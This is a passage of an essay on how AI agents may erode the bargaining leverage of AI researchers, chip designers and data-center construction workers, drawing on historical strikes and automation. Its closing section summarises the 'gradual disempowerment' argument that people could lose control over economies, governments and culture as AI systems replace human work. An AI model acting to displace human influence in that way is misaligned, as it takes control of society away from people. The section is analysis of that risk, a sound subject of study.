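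A designers' strike would also take a long time to have its full effect. Chips due next year are mostly past the early stages of design, so refusing to start new ones would matter mainly in two or three years. By then, AI agents may be able to do more of the design work. They could also improve existing designs in the meantime, as they did with BOOM.

### Companies that own the tools and data

As agents replace designers, some of the designers' leverage passes to the companies that own what the agents need, most clearly the firms that make electronic design automation (EDA) software. A chip company that runs thousands of agents has to run far more simulations, so it may depend even more on Synopsys or Cadence. Architect Labs says it can regenerate and recheck Redwood within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for full-chip runs, which have to wait for EDA software (凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款*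 (2026)).

Chip manufacturers also have leverage because they own detailed data on how their circuits behave. Confidentiality agreements kept Cui and colleagues from showing agents the data for a modern manufacturing process, so the agents used data from an open process that is decades old. When the researchers tested BLOOM on a modern process, its slowest signal path was about 14% longer than the original processor's. BLOOM would still be faster because it does more work per clock tick, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.34. Chip companies also have private records of past designs and their faults, which agents could learn from.

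General-purpose agents have also taken analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, from specification to sign-off, but again on the open manufacturing process (*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026)). A company that owns data on modern processes, or can negotiate access to it for its agents, could remove this obstacle without any advance in AI.

The leverage designers lose therefore goes mostly to other companies, whose owners may use it to charge higher prices. Governments can use it as well. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of EDA software to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. Employees of an EDA firm could refuse to update its tools for new manufacturing processes, but customers could keep using the versions they had.

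Krishna and colleagues expect agents to weaken the EDA firms by making it easier to switch between tools. VerCore's agent used free, open-source software for its layout, but for an academic process that no factory uses. Customers designing a commercial chip would also have to trust the new tool with a very expensive manufacturing order, which would probably slow any change.

### Does a shortage of engineers help them?

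About 53% of semiconductor companies report difficulty finding engineers who know advanced electronic design automation (EDA) platforms, according to 虎嗅网. This shortage gives designers leverage now, but also gives employers a strong reason to automate. The industry spends more than $80 billion a year on chip-design labor, so cutting that by a quarter would save more than $20 billion, compared with roughly $12.5 billion in revenue from all EDA tools in 2025.

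The shortage may not protect designers for long, because OpenAI and Synopsys want their model to learn to operate EDA tools. Krishna and colleagues expect senior engineers to keep their jobs for their judgment while agents take over most other engineering work. They imagine a team of 100 splitting into small groups, each designing its own chip in three to six months. If one group refused to work, the company could continue with the other groups' designs.

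Chip companies have so far been cautious about design agents. A typical trial involves fewer than ten people and lasts 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand it. Designers at a company that has just begun a trial may have a year or more before managers trust the agents enough to rely on them in a strike. But ChipAgents says more than 120 semiconductor companies already use its product, and a strike would give other companies a reason to adopt agents sooner.

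## How long will AI data centers need construction workers?

AI agents can write code and test chip designs, but they can't pull cable through a ceiling, so construction workers will probably keep their leverage longer than most AI researchers and chip designers. They could delay new data centers by refusing to build them, but so far their unions have mostly used their influence to get more built.

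### From bare ground to running chips

Crews first level the land, dig trenches and pour foundations. Ironworkers put up the steel frame, and other crews add the roof and walls. By late August, workers at OpenAI's Michigan campus had laid about 45 miles of duct for electrical cables and put up 12,000 tons of steel, according to Related Companies' *Related Digital, Oracle, Walbridge, Blackstone and Labor Leaders Celebrate* (2026). The workforce there had grown from around 700 to more than 1,800.

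Electricians then bring in high-voltage power, install transformers to lower the voltage, and run cables to the racks that hold the chips. They also connect batteries and backup generators. Pipefitters install the pipes, pumps and chillers that carry heat away. Finally, in commissioning, technicians test each part and then the whole system. They might cut the outside power to check that the batteries and generators take over before any computer goes down.

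Electrical work is usually the largest cost in building a data center. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the main American electricians' union, estimates in *The DATA CENTER Surge* that 45% to 70% of the construction budget goes to the electrical subcontractor. That money presumably pays for equipment as well as labor, so electricians probably make up a smaller share of the workforce.

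The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, seems to fit this. Its developer, Crusoe, counted 7,000 workers at the site each day in late 2025 (w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*). Rosendin, the electrical contractor, had about 1,800 workers there at its peak (Bernstein, 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*), roughly a quarter of Crusoe's daily count. Rosendin brought in people from 37 states for its projects in the region. Oracle told Chow (2026, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*) that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours on the first Abilene campus by June 2026. That averages 2,500 hours each, more than a year of full-time work.

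### Too few electricians

Builders struggle to find almost every kind of skilled worker, especially electricians. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 87% of construction firms had openings for craft workers. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81% had difficulty, as did 76% to 79% of those trying to hire mechanics, air-conditioning technicians or concrete workers. Labor shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, while 29% blamed late or scarce electrical equipment. The survey covers all kinds of construction, but firms that worked on data centers most often named the supply of workers or subcontractors as their main challenge.

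*A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the lack of electricians the number one problem slowing the company's American data centers. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved completion dates for some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of labor. Oracle disputed this and said its projects were on schedule.

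An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, so someone who starts today may not qualify until 2031. Applications for commercial apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. Technology companies are now paying for more places, which should weaken electricians' leverage, but not for several years.

In the meantime, employers compete for existing electricians. Data center work can pay up to 30% more (Paoli, 2025, *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*). The owner of a small electrical firm in Abilene told the Texas Tribune that he paid $20 an hour and had lost five workers to data centers paying $35.

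Companies can afford to pay construction workers more because delays cost so much. If a data center holds $10 billion worth of chips that stay useful for five years, each week the chips sit idle wastes about $38 million. For less than that, the company could double the pay of 1,800 electricians for eight weeks, even if they normally earn $59.50 an hour, the rate for fully trained union electricians around Washington, D.C. Workers who finish and test the building therefore have more immediate leverage than those who level the ground, since a company may still be able to make up for an early delay or postpone its chip deliveries.

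Construction workers also depend more on data centers than they used to. American construction spending in July was 3.8% lower than a year earlier, while data center construction hit a record (KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026)). An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, told Labor Notes that data centers made up 60% of the work in her local branch of the IBEW, an electricians' union (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026)). In Emerson's terms, the companies and these electricians have become more dependent on each other.

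### Moving the work into factories

Factory-built modules already reduce work on site. At Abilene, Rosendin got 60% of the electrical infrastructure from a subsidiary that assembles it elsewhere. Bernstein writes that this dramatically reduced the labor needed on site, but gives no figure for the hours saved. Electricians still had to place, connect and test the modules, and Rosendin still needed its 1,800 workers.

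Suppose a power unit takes 100 hours of labor to assemble on site, and a factory can do 60 hours of that work in 30. The unit then takes 70 hours of labor, 40 of them on site. Electricians could still delay the whole building by refusing to do those 40 hours, because the unit is useless until someone connects it. But the company would need fewer replacements to get through a strike, and connecting standard factory-built units may take less skill than building everything from parts.

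Prefabrication moves some of the leverage to factory workers. IBEW describes a prefabrication shop in Frederick, Maryland, where 120 union members make parts for data centers in Virginia. A strike there might delay several sites at once. But a company can stockpile modules or buy them from another factory, possibly in another country, whereas the final connections have to be made on site.

### Robots on the building site

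Contractors also use robots that each do a single task. Some print the floor plan onto bare concrete to show crews where walls and pipes go. Others, such as Hilti's Jaibot, drill holes in ceilings for the bolts that hold up pipes and cable trays. Self-driving excavators can dig trenches, and welding robots can join pipes, mainly in workshops. People still move many of these machines around the site, supply them with materials, deal with anything missing from the plans and check the results.

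There is little public evidence on how much labor such robots save across a whole data center. A robot can be very good at its task without saving much labor overall. If electricians spend 5% of their hours drilling, and a robot cuts that time by two-thirds, the project saves about 3% of their hours. Contractors expect AI to change office work most. In the contractors' survey, 67% expected a large effect on estimating and bidding, and 62% on scheduling and planning.

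A general-purpose robot could threaten electricians' leverage much more, but it would have to climb ladders, pull heavy cable through tight spaces, do delicate work with its hands and diagnose failed circuits. It would also have to work safely around other people and lethal voltages. No company is known to have wired a data center with such robots.

This could change faster than builders expect, especially if AI agents speed up robotics research as they have sped up AI research. But companies would have to manufacture each robot, which takes much longer than copying an AI agent. If a robot worked half as fast as a person but twice as many hours a day, the Abilene site would have needed about 7,000 robots. Robot makers would probably need years to supply every large site, even once the robots worked well.

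AI could also reduce electricians' leverage without robots. A system that used video from a worker's camera to explain each step might let beginners do jobs that now require a fully trained electrician. Contractors already seem willing to use less experienced workers. The Columbus apprentice said data center sites were hiring mostly apprentices and lower-tier temporary workers, with "almost no journeymen", the fully trained electricians who are supposed to teach them.

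### Agreements instead of strikes

Any strike by construction workers at a large American AI data center since the start of 2025 has attracted little attention. Unions have mostly signed agreements rather than gone on strike. The project labor agreement in Michigan covers 14 trades and should provide more than 2,500 union jobs. It is the first under a memorandum between OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the federation those trades belong to.

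In the memorandum, OpenAI and NABTU agreed to work together on training, labor standards, safety, policy and project approvals. The unions got jobs and apprenticeships, and OpenAI got skilled workers and a politically useful ally. The announced terms don't limit what OpenAI may do with a finished data center.

Many electricians couldn't easily strike even without a project labor agreement, because IBEW construction contracts commonly send disputes to arbitration. Labor Notes' *Low Voltage Electricians Strike for First (and Last?) Time in Unit's History* (2024) describes a Seattle local as unusual within the IBEW for having any effective right to strike. Eight weeks into a strike by its members, who install data and alarm systems, employers offered a contract that would have taken this right away. The strikers eventually won a raise of $12.50 an hour in wages and benefits over three years,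 but not the radios they wanted for basements without cell service (Labor Notes' *Low Voltage Electricians Live to Strike Another Day* (2024)).

Individual workers have refused data center jobs, sometimes because of AI itself. For *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, Haskins (2026) interviewed Ryan, an IBEW member who turns down these jobs because he distrusts the companies and governments that will control AI. He can do this because his union offers him jobs one at a time. But if data centers are going to be built anyway, he would rather union members build them.

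Other workers are much less free to refuse. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) quotes an electrical tester on a week-by-week contract at a Google site in Belgium. After almost ten hours of work, he agreed to run two more tests without his protective suit because "people have been fired after saying no". Electricians at Abilene who told Chow about 60-hour weeks and a lack of cold drinking water spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements.

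Collective demands about AI have come mainly from people who don't build data centers. Leaders of American unions for nurses, flight attendants and office workers want to limit construction, largely because they fear that employers will use AI for surveillance, automation and union busting. In Norway, the leader of Fellesforbundet, a large union whose members include industrial workers, told the government to stop all new data centers. But *Fellesforbundet krever full stopp for nye datasentre* (Hellesnes, 2026) reports that he was worried about having enough electricity for industry.

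### Would the data centers get built anyway?

Mark McManus, president of the American plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said that if his union refused on principle to work on data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built" (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). But he also said his members work on more than 90% of American data center projects. Contractors already can't find enough pipefitters, so many of those projects would probably be late if all of his members refused.

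His case is better in the long run. Unions supply roughly a third of the labor on data centers, by one industry estimate, and nonunion contractors could train more people. This happened to an IBEW local in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, which had 90% of the area's electrical work until the 1980s. Hundreds of its members took well-paid jobs on a nuclear power plant, which left other customers short of electricians. Nearly 1,000 nonunion electricians also joined the project on temporary terms. When the plant was finished, contractors hired the people the union had trained, and the local now has 3% of the work.

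A refusal also has to come at the right time. A company can choose another site before construction starts, but it can't move a half-finished building, so workers have the most leverage once the frame is up and expensive equipment is arriving. A project labor agreement normally stops them from striking at that stage. When the building is finished, the crew moves on to other projects and the data center runs without them, although it still needs technicians and an electricity supplier.

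Plans for new sites change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, while work continued on seven Stargate sites around the country. Don Slaiman, an IBEW official in the Washington area, argues that if unions say no, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker.

But companies are running out of places to build. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approvals for new data centers, about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses, and in November voters approved 45 of 46 local measures to restrict them. In Maryland, local politicians put one developer's plans on hold even though it had offered $110 million for schools and amenities. Construction workers in places that still allow data centers should gain some leverage. Residents who can block a project may have even more, and they would keep it if robots took over the building work, because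 a data center would still need land and permits.

### Jobs or a slower AI race

Most construction workers have good reasons to want data centers. During the 2008 recession, nearly one in four IBEW construction members was out of work. The union's Washington local has doubled its membership since 2018, to more than 14,700, and data centers provide at least half of its members' hours.

Building trades unions have therefore opposed limits on construction. In May, the IBEW urged its members to lobby Congress against a ban on data centers, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Unions also fought a proposed moratorium in Maine, which was later vetoed. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that electricians' and plumbers' unions have partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums.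 For now, these unions are probably speeding up AI development.

Their members are less united. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine union locals that build data centers, and many worried about higher utility bills, poor training and their union's reputation in the community. Two electricians used false names because union officers didn't want members to criticize the projects publicly. In one national poll, 75% of Americans opposed new data centers near them. A few senior union officials have started to look for compromises.

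Stephen Lerner, who has organized workers for 50 years, wants unions to join the opposition to data centers. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he warns that union members may concentrate on data center projects and lose other work to nonunion firms, much as they did in Baton Rouge. Unions represented 80% of American construction workers at the end of World War II and represent 11% now. Lerner's argument is based on unions' own interests, so it may persuade more members than a warning about AI would. But a union that accepted it might spread its members across more kinds of projects, which would slow AI only a little.

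### Which workers lose their leverage first?

| Workforce | What AI already does | What still needs people | What a strike would delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Most coding and many routine experiments | Choosing directions, judging results, key parts of training | The next model, probably within weeks or months |
| Chip designers | Much logic code and testing | Specifications and final approval | New chips, mostly in two or three years |
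| Construction workers | Little of the physical work | Wiring, pipework, final connections and tests | New data centers, from the next one due to open |

Researchers who mainly write code or run well-defined experiments will probably lose their leverage first, and many already have less than they did a year ago. Most chip designers will probably lose theirs next, because chip companies are slower to trust AI agents. Electricians and pipefitters will probably keep their leverage longest, but a few senior researchers or chip architects may be harder to replace than most people on a building site.

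Construction workers' place in this order is the least certain. Better robots could arrive suddenly if AI agents solve problems that have held back robotics for decades. Electricians could also lose leverage without automation, if enough apprentices qualify or if investment in data centers collapses. They would then compete for work, as they did during the 2008 recession.

If AI automates research before construction, researchers may lose the power to slow AI development while electricians still have it. Hundreds of the researchers have publicly asked for a way to slow down, but the electricians' union is lobbying against bans on data centers.

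## Did refusal slow earlier waves of automation or speed them up?

An employer learns from a strike how much it depends on the strikers, which gives it a reason to find a way to do without them. AI researchers who walked out might win a concession, but their lab might then put more effort into automating their jobs.

Strikes have sometimes backfired by speeding up automation. In nineteenth-century England they led employers to pay for new machines, but some of the workers who ran those machines stayed powerful for decades. The most sudden defeats usually came when workers struck against an employer that could already manage without them.

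### A machine built to beat a strike

In the early 1820s, Lancashire cotton mills depended on the spinning mule, a machine with hundreds of spindles and a moving carriage. The mule drew out and twisted the thread, but a skilled man had to push the carriage back and wind the thread evenly onto the spindles. A fairly small number of these spinners could halt a mill.

During a strike in 1824 and 1825, mill owners asked Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, for a mule that would do this part by itself. He patented his "self-acting" mule in 1825. *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982), by the historian Tine Bruland, uses it as one of three cases to argue that employers sought some new machines specifically to get around strikers. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) adds the boilermakers' strike of 1837, after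 which the engineer William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine to do the strikers' work. Some of the testimony behind these accounts comes from employers and critics of unions, who had an interest in telling workers that strikes backfire. But spinners' wages hadn't risen before Roberts built his machine, so a pay rise can't explain the timing.

The self-acting mule still needed a minder to watch over it. He also recruited and supervised the piecers, the assistants who mended broken threads. William Lazonick, an economic historian, argued in 1979 that British employers kept the minders largely because they relied on them to manage the other workers. In *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981), he notes that both employers and piecers tried and failed to undermine this system. His wage figures imply that in the 1890s, some 70 years after the patent, a minder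 in the mill town of Oldham still earned about twice as much as his senior piecer.

The minders lost much of their old skill but kept a role their employers needed. A researcher who switches from writing code to directing AI agents may be in a similar position, at least until the agents need less direction.

Spinners at one New England mill fared worse. The superintendent told T. M. Young, an English writer who toured American mills in 1902, that his mule spinners had been giving trouble. One Saturday, after they had gone home, the mill's staff took sledgehammers to a roomful of their spinning machines, called mules. The mill then filled the room with ring frames, a different kind of spinning machine, and hired girls to run them.

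Refusal could also slow automation. In 1830, English farm laborers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in the Swing riots, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines didn't return on the old scale. Farmers gained little from the machines because labor was cheap in winter, so a modest threat was enough to deter them. The Luddites, who attacked textile machinery two decades earlier, faced manufacturers who had far more to gain from it. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, the journalist Brian Merchant describes one such machine, the wide knitting frame, which made inferior stockings but made them faster and with less skilled workers.

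### Do strikes generally lead to automation?

Aurich and Dittmar matched more than 500 reports of strikes in The Times of London, from 1790 to 1849, with patents in 21 industries. Each additional report of a strike in an industry was associated with 1.2% more patents there in the same year, and with 2.3% more in textiles. After Parliament legalized unions in 1824, each report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6% increase in patents. Differences in wages and output didn't explain the results.

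The new textile patents were increasingly for jobs that unions hadn't organized before 1824. Employers apparently wanted machines that unorganized workers could run, as well as machines that needed no workers. But a patent doesn't show that anyone used the machine, and some inventions took many years to reach factories.

More recent evidence is mixed. Presidente (2020), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, studied industrial robots in richer countries between 1995 and 2013. He compared how industries with many and few strikes responded as computer chips, and therefore robots, became cheaper. When chip prices fell by 10%, industries where unusually many workers had gone on strike before 1995 bought about 60 more robots a year, or 14% of the average. But the number of days lost per striking worker made no clear difference, so the result depends on how one measures strikes.

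Presidente's explanation is that workers have more bargaining power when their employer can't get its investment back. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a plant that will produce $150 million worth of goods, and its workers can bargain for half of what the company would lose if they walked out. If it could resell the plant for the full $100 million, it would lose only $50 million, so the workers would get $25 million. If nobody else could use the plant, the company would lose the whole $150 million, so the workers would get $75 million. That would leave the company with $75 million, less than the plant cost, so it would have been better off using robots or not building the plant.

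A later version of the paper, Presidente (2022), found that industries with a lot of unrecoverable investment bought roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more robots a year per thousand workers in countries with stronger labor rights or broader union agreements. Presidente cautions that strong labor institutions may not have caused the difference.

Workers may also encourage automation by cooperating with it. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) analyzed a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots, a sizable difference when only about 7% of all workplaces used them. Past strikes didn't explain the difference. It disappeared once the researchers accounted for employees' influence over matters such as training and working hours, which suggests that these bodies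 made robots easier to introduce.

National institutions may explain why the studies disagree. *The robots strike back* (2026) covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017 and finds no conclusive link between strikes and robots overall. Strikes were associated with more automation where the law left labor relations mostly to employers and workers, and with less where regulation and cooperation were stronger. American labor relations are much closer to the former, so a strike at an American lab or chip company is probably more likely to speed up automation than one in, say, Sweden.

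Employers also automate when workers are expensive or scarce, even without a labor conflict. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compares similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and finds that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel studied American farms after the US government stopped admitting Mexican farmworkers under the bracero program at the end of 1964. They found that tomato growers quickly adopted a harvesting machine that already existed. For crops that no machine could pick, the labor shortage didn't lead to new machines, and growers produced less.

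New technology can also make workers more or less willing to strike. *More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, finds that strikes increased after electricity arrived in early twentieth-century Sweden. Workers were mostly demanding better terms, not resisting machines. Robots, by contrast, seem to have weakened unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) finds that union membership fell in western European regions more exposed to robots, as employment moved away from unionized industries.

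### Did oil take power away from coal miners?

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped workers win the vote and the welfare state. Industrial countries needed huge numbers of miners, who worked underground with little supervision. Trains carried the coal along a few main lines, so miners, railroad workers and dockers could together cut off a country's energy.

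Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines moved much of the oil, and a tanker could change course if workers closed a port. Mitchell argues that American planners promoted oil in Europe after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

Historians have raised several objections. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on coal without becoming democracies. Oil was often cheaper and more convenient, and cars needed it, so countries had plenty of reasons to switch that were unrelated to strikes. Oil workers could also be powerful. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, which helped bring down the shah.

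Britain's miners also won a concession and then lost a strike while coal remained essential. In 1925 the government avoided a strike by subsidizing miners' wages for nine months, and used that time to organize volunteers and emergency transport. Unions called a general strike in support of the miners in May 1926, but it collapsed after nine days. The miners held out for months longer and then accepted worse terms.

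In 1972 and 1974 the miners won large raises by causing power shortages. Margaret Thatcher's government backed down from closing mines in 1981, but then built up large stocks of coal at power stations. When most miners struck in March 1984, the stations used these stocks and burned much more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike failed after a year. Oil weakened the miners, as Mitchell's theory predicts, but the government also relied on the coal stocks and the mines that stayed open.

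An AI lab can move computing work from one data center to another, much as an oil company can reroute a tanker. It has much less choice about where it gets its most advanced chips.

### Air traffic controllers who seemed irreplaceable

On August 3, 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 American air traffic controllers went on strike, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's report *Air Traffic Control System*. Their union, PATCO, wanted a $10,000 raise and shorter hours. Its members appeared to have very strong leverage, since planes can't safely fly through busy airspace without controllers.

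PATCO, the air traffic controllers' union, had already shown its leverage in 1970, when more than 2,000 controllers called in sick and nearly halted commercial flights. That history led the airlines and the government to prepare detailed plans long before the 1981 strike, according to the ABA Journal article *August 5, 1981*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the controllers' employer, put about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 nonstriking controllers and 900 military controllers to work, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*. It also reduced the number of planes they had to handle, with major airports cutting peak-time flights by half. This let about 5,900 people keep the system running at 75% to 83% of its scheduled capacity for airlines.

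Federal employees had no right to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return to work, then fired more than 11,000 of them. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that the FAA planned to triple the 1,800 controllers it trained each year, and that 1,763 people in New York City applied for the strikers' jobs in the first five hours.

This victory left the government short of experienced controllers for years. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 13,200 fully qualified controllers before the strike, about 3,400 after it, and only about 8,300 by September 1985. In 1986 GAO urged the FAA to restrict air traffic, after the Flight Safety Foundation judged the system less safe than before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the agency still about 700 controllers short of its goal, a gap of 4%. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986)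 reported that 94% of the fired controllers were interested in coming back, so the FAA could have filled many of these jobs much sooner.

The controllers were as hard to replace as they believed, but they underestimated how much their employer would endure. Reagan may have feared that giving in would encourage other federal employees to strike, which would have made defeating the controllers worthwhile even at great expense.

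Soon after the strike, the FAA also published a plan to modernize the whole air traffic control system, including software that would take over some of the controllers' decisions. The most ambitious part fell years behind schedule, and the agency abandoned much of it in 1994. The strike had given the FAA a strong reason to automate controllers' work, but the computers weren't good enough to replace them.

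### The newspaper plant at Wapping

British newspaper printers had held leverage for generations because they could hold up production, and a newspaper loses nearly all its value if it comes out a day late. In late 1978 the owners of The Times and The Sunday Times shut both papers to make the printers accept computerized typesetting and smaller crews. The papers stayed closed for almost a year. When they returned, journalists still couldn't send their articles straight to the typesetting system, and the printers kept most of their control over production.

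Rupert Murdoch, who bought the papers in 1981, prepared differently. His company equipped a plant at Wapping, in east London, with computers and presses while telling the unions that the plant was for a new evening paper. The electricians' union helped him recruit a separate workforce. He also arranged to deliver the papers by truck instead of rail, because railroad workers might have supported the printers.

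About 6,000 workers went on strike on January 24, 1986. Murdoch fired them, and his four national papers kept coming out. Most of his journalists crossed the picket lines and typed their articles directly into the new system. A leaked letter showed that the company's lawyers had advised dismissing the workforce during a strike as the cheapest way to get rid of them, so the workers' strongest form of leverage had become useful to their employer.

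The printers picketed for more than a year, but new laws limited sympathy action by other unions, and a court seized the funds of the largest print union. The unions gave up in February 1987. The company then paid the strikers compensation but did not rehire them. Other national newspapers soon introduced similar technology and cut their printing staff.

Murdoch's secrecy might have caused him more legal trouble in the United States. Gantt describes a case in which a federal appeals court found that an employer's secret hiring of permanent replacements showed an unlawful purpose, to "break a union". But the case concerned replacement workers, and a lab wouldn't need to hide its AI agents because it already uses them every day.

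### Dockworkers who put a price on machines

For years the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, used work rules to limit the size of loads and keep extra men in each crew. But its leader, Harry Bridges, came to believe that the machines would arrive anyway, and that the union should sell its consent while employers still needed it.

Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers could bring in machines and use smaller crews. In return, they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the new methods. Temporary and partly registered workers got much less protection. The economist Paul Hartman later estimated that employers saved far more than they paid.

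The union lost many jobs over the following decades as shipping containers replaced loose cargo, but it kept much of its power because someone still had to operate the cranes, ships couldn't easily unload anywhere else, and the union controlled who could do the work. In 1971 its members went on strike for 134 days in all, partly over containers, and won a new pay guarantee. Their successors are among the country's best-paid manual workers.

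The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) tried to keep the most advanced machines out of East and Gulf coast ports. About 45,000 of its members struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% raise over six years. The two sides left automation for later talks. President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union's position in December, and the next month employers agreed to a contract that runs until 2030. It bans fully automated equipment and ties some new semi-automated cranes to additional jobs.

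The 1960 agreement mostly protected people who already had jobs, while the 2025 contract protects the jobs themselves. Hollywood's writers and actors have won somewhat similar protection through limits on how studios use AI. Protecting jobs also helps future workers, but gives employers a stronger reason to fight the union when the contract expires.

### Why some workers kept their leverage

How well an employer had prepared seems to have mattered more than how important the work was. Times printers were as necessary to the old production process in 1986 as in 1978, but by 1986 Murdoch had another process that didn't need them. Coal still generated most of Britain's electricity when the miners lost in 1985. In both cases, an earlier victory by the workers had given the other side a reason to prepare and several years to do it.

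Controlling a bottleneck helped workers only if their employer couldn't get around it for long. The dockworkers had this advantage because importers can send some cargo to another coast but can't move the ports. Air traffic controllers also controlled a bottleneck, but the FAA could reduce traffic until fewer people could handle it. An AI lab could similarly drop its less promising experiments.

Workers also did better when they acted before the new technology worked well. *Labor Unions Can Counterbalance the Big Tech Oligarchy* (Burns, 2025) recounts the historian David Noble's argument that workers should resist a machine while it is still a prototype that managers don't fully understand. But at Fiat in 1980, a strike against mass layoffs collapsed after about a month even though the company's new robots were performing poorly. Managers had offered money to workers who left voluntarily,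 and white-collar staff marched against the strike.

Outside support made a large difference. The ILA had the next president on its side, while PATCO faced a sitting president determined to beat it. The Wapping printers lost partly because members of another union took over their work. If a lab's researchers struck alone, the lab would probably find some managers, contractors or colleagues willing to run its AI agents.

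These cases may make AI workers' prospects look better than they are. The self-acting mule could spin cotton but couldn't manage piecers, so the minders still had work they could withhold. A riveting machine couldn't replace carpenters who walked out. But an AI system that could do almost any mental task might soon be able to do the new roles workers moved into. Unlike the mule, it could also help improve its own replacement.

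Labs would also find it easier to prepare for a refusal. Murdoch had to equip a whole plant in secret, and the FAA needed years to train new controllers, whereas a lab's fallback improves whenever its agents get better at their everyday work. But as long as agents can't do every job, some workers could keep their leverage for years, as the minders did.

The argument that a strike would backfire is also weaker for AI researchers, because frontier labs are already trying to automate AI research as fast as they can. A walkout would give them little additional reason to do it. Chip companies and building contractors have been more cautious, so a strike by their workers could speed up automation much more.

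## Why might lost leverage mean lost control over society?

The printers who lost their jobs at Wapping could still vote and look for other work. Rupert Murdoch no longer needed them, but other employers did, and so did the government that taxed their wages. If AI systems took over most kinds of work, nearly all employers might stop needing people, and the government might need them less too. Some researchers think people could then lose control over society, even if no AI system set out to take it.

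Most people could plausibly lose power to a small elite in this way. It's harder to see how everyone would lose it, including the heads of governments and AI companies.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case. Their paper extends the idea of alignment from AI systems to whole societies, so an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument has six premises:

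1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also do the work and thinking that these systems depend on.
3. AI can replace that work and thinking, which would weaken both kinds of influence.
4. Where an economy or government already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
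5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence in all of them together, they may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

One premise is that people have influence just by taking part in the economy. A government funds schools partly because parents vote, but also because educated workers pay more tax. Parents benefit from the tax motive without having to threaten anyone. If AI did most of the work, parents' votes would be the government's only remaining reason to fund schools.

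Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas could spread only through people, so a movement that ruined its followers' lives tended to die out. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how much it hurt the people who believed it.

Each of these losses could then make the others worse. Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI and spends some of the savings on lobbying. The government, which now gets more of its revenue from that company and less from workers, loosens the rules on automation. Other companies then automate too, and people who have grown up with AI managers accept AI officials as normal. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose customers to a competitor that let AI make them.

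People could begin to lose control well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams that combine people and AI assistants. A marketing team that accepts nearly everything its assistant proposes may outsell a team that thinks for itself, even if nobody on the first team shares the values in its advertisements. People would still have the jobs, but their own judgment would have less influence.

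### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their needs or protect themselves. Suppose people receive $60 trillion of a $100 trillion world economy. If the economy grows to $2,000 trillion and people receive 6% of it, they have $120 trillion, which is twice as much as before but a tenth of their old share. If they receive only 1%, they have $20 trillion and are much poorer than before. Even the $120 trillion could buy less if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

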